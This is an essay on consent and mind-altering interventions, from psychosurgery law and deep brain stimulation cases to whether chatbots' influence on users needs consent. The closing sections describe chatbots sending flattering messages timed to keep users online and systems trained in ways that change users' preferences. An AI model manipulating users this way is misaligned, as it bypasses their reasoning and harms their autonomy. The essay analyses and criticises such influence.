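England and Wales have kept individual review under section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983. It applies to any operation that destroys brain tissue or its functioning to treat mental disorder, whether or not the patient is detained. The patient must consent, and no relative or court can consent for them. An independent doctor and two people who are not doctors must all certify that the patient is capable of consenting and has done so. The doctor must also certify that the treatment is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care. Chandler and colleagues described the law this way in early 2021. Parliament has since amended the Act, so some details may have changed.

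The two lay members are an advantage over California's panel of three doctors. Judging whether a patient understands an operation and wants it for her own reasons takes more than medical knowledge, and someone outside medicine may be quicker to notice if she is trying to please her psychiatrist.

A strict rule of personal consent prevents some patients from ever having the operation. Chandler and colleagues give the example of people with severe intellectual disabilities who repeatedly injure themselves. The commission wanted surgeons to gather evidence first from patients who were freer to choose, but that is hard to do for a problem found mainly in people who cannot consent. Scotland allows an operation on an incapable patient who does not object if an independent doctor and two lay people support it and the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, finds it is in the patient's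 best interests. That seems better than refusing outright when someone is suffering badly, but the court needs to ask whether the surgery would relieve the patient or only make him easier to look after.

New South Wales bans psychosurgery, even for a capable adult who asks for it. According to Chandler and colleagues' 2021 review, the ban covers lesions and electrodes meant mainly to influence thoughts, emotions or behaviour, but exempts treatment for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and Tourette syndrome. In 2019 the maximum fine for a surgeon who broke the ban was about 5,500 Australian dollars.

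The neighbouring state of Victoria allowed the same operations if the patient consented and a mental health tribunal approved. Someone in Sydney with severe OCD could therefore travel to Melbourne for an operation that was an offence at home, if she could afford it. The ban protects patients from pressure, but it also stops a capable patient from choosing the operation after careful thought. Victoria's tribunal could deal with pressure while restricting her less.

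### Surgery for heroin addiction in China

In the early 2000s, surgeons at several Chinese hospitals tried to cure heroin addiction by destroying tissue in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure involved in wanting. They operated on several hundred people with little outside control before the health ministry halted the practice in 2004. Some patients stayed off heroin, but others relapsed. Surgeons also reported memory problems and weakened motivation.

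A person addicted to heroin can have good reasons to want such an operation. If he is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, losing the craving would bring him closer to the person he wants to be. But the nucleus accumbens is also involved in other desires, and destroying part of it may weaken some he wants to keep. He could not weigh that risk properly until surgeons had treated a small number of patients and followed them for years. A national board like the one the American commission proposed could have required this before surgeons operated on hundreds of people.

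According to Chandler and colleagues, China's health ministry issued stricter rules in 2008. Only approved hospitals may perform psychiatric brain surgery, and a medical ethics committee must approve each case. Surgeons may operate only for severe OCD, depression or anxiety that has not responded to other treatment, so addiction does not qualify.

In an American state without a psychosurgery law, a private surgeon could probably have offered the same operation. The United States had no comparable wave of addiction surgery, so professional caution and the fear of lawsuits, on which Califano had relied in 1978, may have helped prevent one. But these restraints depend on colleagues who disapprove and patients who can sue, and both may be missing when a heroin user's family is desperate for a cure.

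## Deep brain stimulation from the 1990s to 2026: adjustable desires and continuing consent

The Chinese surgeons who treated heroin addiction could not put back the tissue they had destroyed in the nucleus accumbens. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons can target the same structure with implanted electrodes that pass a continuous current into the brain, and a doctor can later strengthen, weaken or stop the current. Surgeons have used DBS since the 1990s, mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. They use it more rarely for OCD and depression, and these uses would have counted as psychosurgery under the 1977 commission's definition.

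Unlike a lobotomy patient, who could compare his new self only with a memory, a patient with electrodes can judge the treatment with the current on and with it off before deciding whether to continue. The two judgments may differ, and someone then has to decide which one to follow.

### How the stimulator works

The surgeon places thin wires, each with several metal contacts near its tip, in a target deep in the brain. Other wires run under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. A doctor can choose which contacts carry current and set the voltage, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second without opening the skin again.

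For Parkinson's disease, the usual targets are the subthalamic nucleus and part of the globus pallidus, which both help control movement. For OCD, some surgeons choose the nucleus accumbens. Glannon notes in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* that nobody knows exactly how the current alters brain activity or which targets and frequencies are best. One hypothesis is that the current quiets nearby nerve cells much as a lesion would, but only while it flows.

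Tiny differences in electrode position can matter a great deal. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried DBS for depression in Toronto in 2003, aiming at an area beneath the front of the cingulate region. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* reports that their first patient, a former nurse, felt nothing at the lowest contact, even at 9 volts. At a contact half a millimetre higher, at only 6 volts, she asked whether they were doing something to her and described a sudden, great calm. The calm vanished when they switched off the current.

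DBS also carries surgical risks. Glannon cites a study of 18 people with OCD who had 15 serious adverse events between them, including a brain haemorrhage and two infections. The main psychiatric problem was a mild form of mania, which cleared up when doctors adjusted the stimulator.

Switching off the stimulation does not always return a patient to her earlier state. Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, explain that the effects can take up to a few hours to wear off, that inserting the electrodes scars the tissue, and that long stimulation may cause small lasting changes in the brain. They think some effects could become permanent after an unknown period. Some depressed patients have had rebound depression when the stimulation stopped. After a year of stimulation, a patient will also still remember that year and may still owe money she borrowed during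 it.

### A choice between mania and immobility

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. They found no setting that let him both move and think clearly.

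He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because he had the capacity to decide only in that state. He chose stimulation, and they arranged his legal commitment to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

The doctors were right to ask him with the stimulator off, since the current had disabled his judgement when it was on. Still, he was bedridden without it, so he was not choosing from a neutral position. Glannon finds no obvious sign that distress at losing movement had impaired his reasoning. Desperation can be a sensible response to such a situation, and it does not by itself make a patient incapable of deciding. Other people would choose differently. Glannon recalls that Freud took nothing stronger than aspirin for a painful mouth cancer until the very end,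 because he wanted to think clearly.

A harder problem is that the man's choice took away his capacity to reverse it. Glannon compares the choice to an advance directive, in which people give instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. But people with dementia lose that capacity gradually and permanently, whereas this man lost his when the doctors turned the current up and would regain it if they turned it down. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again.

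If the man had competently refused any such review in advance, Glannon would respect that too. This seems to go too far. When he refused, he could not yet have known what years on a psychiatric ward would be like, and a review would keep him in bed for only some hours. If he asked, while manic, for the current to stop, his doctors would have an even better reason to stop it briefly and find out what he thought.

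### A request to be a little happier

Leentjens's patient accepted an altered mind as the price of being able to move. A 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety wanted the altered mood for its own sake. He already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens when he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings on a scale up to 10. Nautilus gives these answers:

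| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both and would not drain the battery too fast. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

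He was being stimulated when he made both the agreement and the request, and there is no sign that he lacked capacity either time. But consent lets a patient refuse a treatment and does not oblige a doctor to supply more of it. Synofzik and his co-authors pointed out that patients don't set their own heart pacemakers. The science writer Lone Frank replied in Nautilus that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

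Frank is right that the comparison is weak, but Synofzik had a better reason for caution. The man had felt 4 volts the day before, so the stimulation itself may have produced his wish for more. In a 1986 case that Frank describes, an American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a control to adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Like Heath's patient B-19, she plainly wanted the current, but wanting it was no evidence that it was good for her.

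The man in Tübingen had asked for much less than that. Synofzik could have offered a slight increase for two weeks, with a fixed date for returning to 3 volts and a talk with someone who knew the patient well. This would have carried some risk of mania. But refusing outright may have helped drive the patient away from medical supervision, perhaps to a doctor who asked fewer questions.

### A new taste in music

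Mr. B., a 59-year-old married man, had lived with OCD for 46 years when he signed a consent form for DBS. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports that he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens in December 2006. Within six months, with the help of behaviour therapy, his score on the usual OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

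About half a year after surgery, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply affected. Music had never been important to him, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. Now he bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites and ignored Cash, apparently without noticing.

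Mr. B.'s doctors chose the stimulation settings, but neither he nor they chose the change in his musical taste. He consented to the treatment before the stimulation began and welcomed the change while it was on. The stimulation continued, and his doctors had no reason to stop it, because he was much better and enjoying himself.

Mantione and colleagues considered whether the man's liking for Cash was a new obsession. They thought it was not, because the music gave him pleasure instead of relieving anxiety, and he did not mind when he couldn't listen. They also wondered whether he liked the music because it suited his new confidence. His old taste returned whenever the current failed, which suggests that the stimulation caused the change, though it may have done so by making him more confident. This is also a single case, and nobody tested his taste without his knowing whether the stimulator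 was on.

Mr. B. did not miss the Rolling Stones when the stimulation was on, or Johnny Cash when it was off, so his contentment in either state was no guide to what he had lost. This mattered little in his case. But if the stimulation had dulled his affection for his wife in the same way, he might have been just as content, and she, rather than he, would have noticed the change.

### How often personality changes

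Cases like these are famous partly because they are unusual. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues reviewed the evidence and argued that ethics writers had come to believe that DBS generally changes personality on the basis of very little data. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies in that review gave significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality, identity or related qualities. Eight studies that examined the question all lacked a control group. Exaggerating the danger can also do harm, because a patient might turn down a useful treatment for fear of becoming someone else.

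Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes seem to be fairly rare and that researchers should count them better, but they disagree about the causes. Gilbert's team wanted to know whether the current changes personality directly, or whether patients change because they are less ill. Testing patients with the current on and off can sometimes answer this. If a patient's personality changes only while the current is on, and his symptoms don't improve, then relief from illness can't explain the change. More often, the relief and the change appear and disappear together, and the test can't separate them. Researchers would then need a comparison group of people who had recovered equally well without DBS, who are hard to find because doctors mostly offer DBS when all other treatments have failed.

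Pugh and colleagues conclude that the change matters morally whatever its cause. That is true for a wife whose husband has lost interest in her. But the cause still matters to the doctor, because if the current is spreading into neighbouring tissue, the doctor may be able to steer it away and keep the treatment's benefit.

Parkinson's disease complicates the research further because the disease itself and the side effects of treatment can alter mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* found no significant difference in personality between DBS patients and patients who took only drugs, though both groups differed from healthy people. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues,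 2025), 17 DBS patients and their close relatives looked back and reported shifts in some traits. People may adjust their memory of an earlier personality to fit what has happened since, so studies that question patients before surgery are more reliable.

One such study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), followed 49 patients and their care partners. Reassuringly, most of the patients did not lose the traits they had most feared losing. Asking about those traits is more useful than averaging a general questionnaire. Ruth, for example, would not have minded becoming a little less sociable, but beforehand she would have minded very much about the violins.

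Another study shows why researchers should question relatives as well. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients and caregivers gave similar ratings of the patient's personality before surgery. Afterwards, caregivers rated the patients as significantly more apathetic and less restrained than the patients rated themselves. A tired caregiver can be unfair, but some DBS patients, like Rylander's lobotomy patients, may be unable to see their own losses.

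A change in personality may be part of the cure for OCD. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that altering thoughts and behaviour is the purpose of treating OCD, while in a movement disorder it is usually a side effect. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, suggest asking whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. A man who no longer spends hours checking the locks has changed a great deal and will probably call the change liberating, but someone should also ask the people he lives with.

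### What depressed patients could expect

Early results in treating depression were very encouraging. Mayberg and Lozano published their first study of six patients in 2005, and Glannon cites a later study in which 12 of 20 patients improved significantly and stayed well for a year. Neither study compared the treatment with a sham treatment.

The American BROADEN trial made that comparison. Surgeons implanted electrodes near Mayberg's target in 90 patients whose depression had resisted other treatments. For six months, doctors stimulated 60 of them, chosen at random, and left the current off in the other 30. The patients did not know which group they were in. Twelve of the 60 stimulated patients (20%) and five of the other 30 (17%) responded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards everyone could have stimulation, and by two years about half of the patients had responded.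 The treatment may work slowly, or doctors may have needed time to find good settings, but by then no unstimulated group remained for comparison.

A patient who had heard only about the 12 in 20 would have greatly overestimated her chances over the first six months. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert cite research that found psychiatric patients referred for brain surgery can have unrealistically high expectations of DBS. They also warn about patients who assume a trial is meant to help them personally or who join because a partner or relative is pressing them to.

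In interviews reported in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, patients and caregivers hoped that DBS would bring back the person who had existed before the illness. The researchers thought this hope reasonable, but warned that nobody comes through years or decades of depression unchanged. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study that followed 11 patients and their caregivers through interviews from before surgery until nine months after it. They were largely unaware that personality change was a risk. All the patients were private and from one region, so others may have been better informed.

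Desperation probably contributes to this. A desperate patient can have full capacity and still pay attention only to the chance of relief, so a warning about her interests makes little impression. One of Mayberg's patients, who once had a drinking problem, went home after surgery and waited for a feeling like intoxication. Mayberg had to tell her there was nothing to wait for. The stimulation had eased her symptoms, and she would have to build the rest of her life herself.

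Doctors also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Mayberg thinks depression is an active pain and wants to remove it. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer of Bonn thinks its central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates a reward pathway to restore enjoyment and desire. Patients ought to know which aim their doctors have. Schläpfer's approach is intended partly to change motivation, so the conversation before surgery should cover what the patient would like to want again, and how she and her doctor would recognise that she wanted too much.

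### Asking with the current on and off

Meier and D'Sa propose using the off switch to test consent. They distinguish stimulation that gives or takes away the capacity to decide, as happened to Leentjens's patient, from stimulation that leaves capacity intact but changes what the patient chooses. In their invented example, a woman with Parkinson's disease, whose stimulator steadies her movements but lowers her mood, develops bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she prefers a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and is readier to choose a harder operation that might remove it. She understands and weighs the facts in both states.

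When a patient seems to lack capacity, they want the doctor to change the stimulator's state at least once and test again. The law of England and Wales supports this, since it requires every practicable step to help a person decide for herself. When a patient has capacity, the doctor should offer to repeat the conversation in the other state. If the answers disagree, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed:

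1. Follow the answer the patient gives in her usual state. She will probably live with the result in that state, unless her settings have to change later.
2. Follow her latest answer, which is normal medical practice. It may come from a state in which she spends little time.
3. Follow her earliest answer. She will have had the least time to think, and the law does not let an earlier decision bind a patient who still has capacity.
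4. Write down her reasons in each state, show her the reasons she gave in the other, and ask again. This takes a lot of time, and she must always read them in one state or the other.
5. Change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice either way. This is often impossible, and it may leave her with little to choose from.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which option is best, because they think the choice depends on disputed ideas about what makes a preference a person's own. For a serious decision that can wait, writing down the reasons seems best. If the woman with cancer reads that she refused the harder operation because "nothing ever works out for me", she and her surgeon can both recognise low mood in that reason. But if she wrote that she would rather spend the summer with her grandchildren than in hospital, she may still agree with it after the current has changed.

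A doctor can offer this test to a patient who has capacity but can't require it, since the patient is free to leave her stimulator alone. Meier and D'Sa also warn that the test suits psychiatric patients less well, because switching off the stimulator may bring back extreme distress or make them a danger to themselves. It would have been an imperfect test for Ruth. If electrodes had relieved her depression, switching them off might have revived her longing for the workshop, but also her despair, and in despair almost any change would have looked like a loss. Her doctor would have needed to listen to what she said in that state without assuming that it expressed her real self.

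### Consent after the operation

A patient on pills has to take each new dose, often when the last has partly worn off. Deep brain stimulation continues until somebody decides to stop it, so the patient usually judges it while under its influence. Pugh and colleagues conclude that doctors must ask for consent and check capacity at several points during treatment. Patients also depend largely on their doctors to adjust the settings, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note, whereas they can stop taking pills on their own.

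Glannon wants a team of neurologists, surgeons, psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and the patient's family to decide whether to offer DBS and then monitor its effects. This mixture is useful because each member notices different things. For example, a neurologist may be pleased that a patient's hand is steady, while his daughter notices that he has stopped calling his friends.

Patients could also leave instructions before surgery. Besides a list like Ruth's of what they would refuse to lose, they could name a relative for the doctors to consult and say when they would want a trial period with the current off. If a patient later became manic, these instructions could guide her doctors. She could overrule the instructions if she still had capacity, but her doctor should first read them back to her and ask what had changed.

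Patients can lose a treatment they want to continue because of its cost. Frank puts the equipment at about $20,000 and the operation and hospital care at $50,000 to $100,000, with a new $5,000 battery every three to five years. A company may see little reason to keep supplying batteries after a trial fails. But some patients recover in a trial that fails overall, as in BROADEN, and by then they may have gone back to work or remarried. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert treat continuity of care as a matter of justice, because patients often depend on very few centres.

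Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. It recorded her brain activity without stimulating it, but she came to feel that it was part of her. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she tried to buy the implant but had to give it up.

Researchers should therefore settle before surgery who will pay for batteries and repairs, and who will adjust the stimulator if their team breaks up. A patient who wants to stop needs the same support, and removal of the device if she asks for it and it is safe. In either case, doctors need to watch for rebound depression. Without these arrangements, she can make only limited use of the right to withdraw, which made DBS look so much better than a lesion.

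### Devices that adjust themselves

In closed-loop stimulation, the device records brain signals and changes its own output in response, so doctors no longer make all the adjustments. According to SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025), doctors at Amsterdam UMC were the first in the world to use the method outside a study, in January 2025. It could spare patients with Parkinson's disease some of the side effects of constant current.

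Using implants to treat mood raises a new difficulty, because anxiety can be either a symptom or a sensible response to danger. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine Robert, a man with bipolar disorder whose implant calms him when it detects strong emotion. He is considering a stressful job in a city far from his family and therapist. Whenever he begins to worry about it, the implant calms him. He takes the job, and his mental health suffers. Robert had agreed to a treatment for extreme moods, but it also removed the ordinary fear that would have made him hesitate.

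Kiener and Douglas think patients should generally know what their implant does, but would report each intervention only if that helped the patient. Constant alerts could make some people anxious, and others might be tempted to turn up the current. This is reasonable for an implant that prevents seizures. But Robert needed to know that the device had been active every time he thought about the job. With a log to check before a big decision, he could have found this out.

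Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, argue that a self-adjusting device may go beyond what the patient consented to when it was implanted. Their hypothetical patient X, who has depression, agrees to an implant that will act on her brain's serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Her doctors tell her that its algorithm will learn and change the settings. Some months later, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and starts stimulating her dopamine reward circuits instead. This prevents the episode, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and loses some of her self-control.

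Tesink and colleagues argue that X's consent to an adaptive device did not cover everything it might do. A surgeon with permission to remove an ovarian cyst must ask before treating suspicious but harmless-looking spots nearby. By the same reasoning, a large departure from X's treatment plan may need new consent. Without it, the euphoria could be what Douglas calls mental interference, which infringes a right unless the person consents.

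Tesink and colleagues then ask who has infringed X's right. The designer and the doctor did not select the new stimulation and may not have known about it in time. The paper therefore considers whether the device could be responsible for the infringement without being to blame. It assumes for the sake of argument that a system is a minimal moral agent if it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, though many philosophers would also require consciousness. Even then, the answer depends on whether the device is separate from X. Tesink and colleagues suggest that if the two had merged into a single agent, her euphoria would be no more of an infringement than a memory that comes to mind without her calling it up.

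That last conclusion is hard to accept, because the more of X's moods an implant produced, the harder it would be to tell the implant apart from her. She would then lose her protection when she needed it most. The argument about consent doesn't need a theory of agency, because X agreed to one treatment and received another. The people who gave her the device are responsible for leaving it free to make that change, even if they could not have predicted how it would behave.

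They could also have restricted it. An electrode affects only the tissue near its contacts, so doctors can fix in advance which contacts the algorithm may use and how much current it may deliver. Tesink and colleagues doubt that a device could wait for a doctor's approval when it has to stop a seizure or an acute episode within moments. Fixed limits avoid that delay. The stimulation might still drift in an unwelcome way within those limits, so X should say at the start which changes in her would call for a new decision. She should also name someone who would notice them, because a euphoric patient is unlikely to complain.

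## Whether influence without surgery needs consent: arguments and models to 2026

An implant can change a patient's mood through a wire in her brain, but a chatbot can reach a user only through words, sounds and pictures, and people don't normally need permission to talk to one another. A friend who secretly puts a mood-lifting drug in your coffee wrongs you even if you feel better for it, while a friend who talks you out of your gloom unasked does not. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) notes that many philosophers and lawyers now accept a right against significant interference with one's mind, but that nobody has properly explained why this right should forbid the drug and allow the conversation.

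The rules for psychosurgery have little bearing on chatbots if consent is required only for drugs, electrical currents and surgery. But if the change in the person is what matters, a chatbot company might need that person's permission for the same reasons a surgeon does.

### Judging an influence by its effect

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a parity principle, under which only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means of changing their mind. In an Oxford talk, he argued that some brain interventions are harmless, while influences that work through ordinary psychology can damage a person's self-control just as much as brain interventions can. He added that psychological influences now threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than brain interventions do.

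Levy has also argued from the extended mind thesis, which holds that a person's mind can include things outside her skull, such as a notebook she relies on. *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* argues that, if so, an intervention is not especially troubling just because it happens inside the head. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the parity principle that depends on this thesis. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* finds it surprising that anyone would use the thesis to discuss brain stimulation, since the technique assumes that thinking happens in the brain. Neither objection applies to the simpler claim in Levy's talk, which doesn't depend on where the mind ends.

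Levy is right that changing someone's mind with an electrode is no worse than doing it with words merely because it uses an electrode. But the philosopher Thomas Douglas has a case that counts against judging influence only by its effects. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* describes a gloomy man called Lucien, who becomes less gloomy after you stimulate his brain while he sleeps. The effect is good, but you seem to have wronged him. A joke at breakfast might have cheered him just as much, and nobody would say you needed his consent to tell it. Levy could reply that the effects differ, because the joke left Lucien free to stay gloomy if he had good reason to. That reply is sensible, but it depends on how the joke worked as well as how Lucien felt afterwards.

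### Reaching the mind through the senses

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the means of influence matter, and have proposed a new criminal offence for severe interventions into other people's minds. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes their distinction between indirect and direct interventions. An indirect intervention is something a person sees, hears, smells or feels, "even if not apprehended or reflected upon consciously". It passes through her psychology before it affects her. A direct intervention reaches the brain by another route, as a drug or an electric current does.

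They draw the line there because people can doubt, dispute or walk away from what they hear, but have no such control over a drug's effects. Bublitz defended the distinction again in *Why Means Matter*, without assuming that the mind is separate from the brain or that natural influences are better than artificial ones.

How directly an influence acts on the brain does not determine how much it controls the person. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Hazem Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them signalled to the third whether to rotate a falling block. They did this by stimulating the visual part of the third player's brain, which produced a flash of light. Sometimes they sent false signals on purpose, so the third player had to judge whether to believe the flash. The stimulation was direct, but it left the player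 as free to think as a spoken instruction would have.

An indirect influence can also give a person no chance to reason about it. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?*, which Douglas co-wrote, gives the example of a colour that reduces aggression by setting off an unconscious process in anyone who sees it. A prisoner in a cell painted that colour sees the paint but can no more assess its effect on him than he could a sedative's. Douglas therefore gives no moral weight to whether an influence works through perception.

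Bublitz and Merkel are right that control is important, but their distinction between direct and indirect influence is only a rough guide to it. It is especially rough for chatbots, whose influence is always indirect, so a careful explanation and a flattering message timed to keep someone online fall into the same class.

### Douglas's test for mental interference

*Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026) offers a test that applies to both surgery and conversation. Douglas argues that each of us has a right against mental interference, much like the right against bodily interference. He argues first that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, and second that cases like Lucien's are hard to explain without such a right.

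Douglas considers five explanations of why stimulating Lucien's brain wrongs him, and thinks they all leave part of the wrong unexplained. One is that you control his mind, but Douglas argues that the wrong would remain even if the stimulation were too unreliable to count as control. Another is that Lucien couldn't avoid it, but stimulating his brain still seems wrong if he knew about the plan and could have locked his bedroom door, but never got around to it.

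His account can be set out as four questions:

1. Did someone's action change the person's mental states, such as her beliefs, moods or desires?
2. Was the change significant?
3. Did the change come about through a process that is insensitive to the reasons for and against it?
4. Did the person consent?

If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, the action probably infringes her right. Douglas says only that the right covers some actions of this kind, so there may be exceptions.

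The second question is a matter of degree. Cassinadri (2025) explains in *The Right to Mental Integrity* that Douglas considers how many mental states the action altered, how central or important they were, and how large and permanent the change was. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about page 99 of his book, Douglas gives two ways a mental state can be important. Trust in the scientific method is important because many other beliefs depend on it. An attachment to a friend who died long ago may affect little else, but it can be important because the person regards it as important.

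The same post leaves open whether the knock-on effects of an interference count towards its seriousness. Suppose the drug in your coffee lifts your gloom, and over the next few days, partly because you feel better, you develop a passion for model trains. Douglas counts the change in mood but is not sure whether to count the new passion. The answer matters a great deal for motivation change. Ruth's doctor was treating her depression, and the loss of her violins may have been a knock-on effect. If so, an account that ignored such effects would leave out the change that troubled her brother most.

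The third question distinguishes the two friends. The drug lifts your gloom whether or not your life gives you reason to be cheerful. The friend who talks to you influences you through reasons, so her effect depends on whether those reasons hold. She may point out that you misread a letter and did get the job, but if it turned out that she had misread it herself, your gloom would return.

Douglas's two main examples involve no drug or current:

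- Subliminal imagery. A video platform flashes a picture too briefly for viewers to notice, so that they come to associate a product with something pleasant. The association forms whether or not the product is any good.
- Loot boxes. A computer game offers players boxes with unpredictable prizes. An occasional valuable prize conditions players to want to keep playing, and the desire can grow whether or not they have good reason to go on.

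The loot box is the more useful example for thinking about chatbots, because the player sees everything and may even know the odds. Knowing the odds does not stop the conditioning. The conditioning may also make her want loot boxes more without making her like them more.

Her consent is doubtful too. She agreed to play a game, and perhaps to buy boxes, but she may never have agreed to let the designer strengthen her desire to play. Patient X similarly agreed to an adaptive implant and then received a treatment she had not discussed. In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post announcing his book, Douglas says only that loot boxes and subliminal images "likely" fall within the right.

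### Where the test becomes hard to apply

Much ordinary influence is insensitive to reasons, such as music that cheers you up or the smell of fresh bread in a shop. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the most important objection that Douglas's project set out to answer is that the right would make some standard marketing wrong. Douglas can reply that most such effects are too small to count, but Cassinadri observes that no clear threshold separates small effects from significant ones. A perfume that makes people feel slightly warmer towards the wearer seems harmless, but one that made everybody fall in love with the chemist who invented it would not, and it is unclear where between the two the wearer would start to need permission.

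People also fall in love without perfume. A colleague's laugh or habit of remembering birthdays may change what someone wants for the rest of her life, and few people would say he needed her consent. The change seems significant, and the process behind it partly insensitive to reasons. It may be one of the exceptions that Douglas's wording allows, but a good test should explain why. One plausible difference from a loot box is that the colleague isn't adjusting his laugh according to records of what has kept thousands of other people attached to him, whereas a companion chatbot's developer may be doing something close to that.

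Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, place most advertising in a grey area between subliminal messages and accurate, balanced information. A conversation with a chatbot can include a sound argument and an attempt to win the user's affection. A company could therefore pass Douglas's test for one message and fail it for the next, and a user who signed a consent form covering "conversation" would not know which kind of message she was accepting.

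### Whether mental integrity is a useful idea

Writers on brain implants often say that people have a right to mental integrity. Zohny and colleagues doubt that these writers have a clear idea of what the right protects. It can't be full control over one's thoughts, because nobody has that. Thoughts come without our choosing them, and you can't decide to believe that the Earth is flat. It can't be freedom from other people's influence either, because that would require living alone. Even a right to be free from harmful influence would be too broad. If someone you love sincerely tells you that you are a disappointment, it may devastate you, but they haven't violated your rights by saying it.

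Zohny and colleagues also set aside privacy, which they consider a separate problem, and the mere fact that a device touches the brain. That leaves interventions that bypass a person's reasoning and reliably make her feel alienated from her own mental states. A patient whose stimulator gives her a sudden boldness that feels alien and distresses her has lost some mental integrity in this sense, even if she fully consented. A man with Parkinson's disease might reasonably accept some alien feelings to be able to walk, and he might gain autonomy as a result.

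This gives the term a clear meaning but makes it a poor guide to when an influence needs consent. Ruth felt no alienation after she sold her tools, and Mr. B. was delighted with Johnny Cash. A thorough change in what someone wants can remove the standards by which the new desire would have seemed foreign, so a test based on alienation will often miss it. Users of chatbots trained to please them are especially unlikely to feel distressed by their own attachment, at least while the service is running.

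Under Cassinadri's wider definition, an intervention violates mental integrity if it lacks consent, bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm, and alienation is only one of several such harms. Rita Leggett, for example, lost abilities as well as a part of what she felt to be herself when she had to give up the implant that warned her of seizures. Even under this definition, somebody still has to decide whether a contented person has been harmed.

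Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel make a more basic objection, which Aas summarises in a reply. They think the right may be superfluous, since familiar rights already explain the wrongs, and that it would demand too much, since people have no general duty to avoid influencing one another. Familiar rights do explain what is wrong with the drug in the coffee, which enters your body without permission, and with a chatbot that deceives you. But a loot box with published odds involves no bodily interference or deception, so anyone who thinks it wrongs the player needs a further explanation. Douglas's right is a reasonable candidate.

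### When a system can change the preferences it serves

Developers have to settle part of this question before anyone uses a chatbot, because they choose what it is trained to achieve. Most training methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead use a model in which the system's actions can change what the person wants.

At each step, the system takes an action a in situation s, while the person is in state of mind θ. The function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's state of mind becomes θ′. The person's rating of the step, R_θ, depends on θ, so one action can change both the situation and the standard by which the person judges it.

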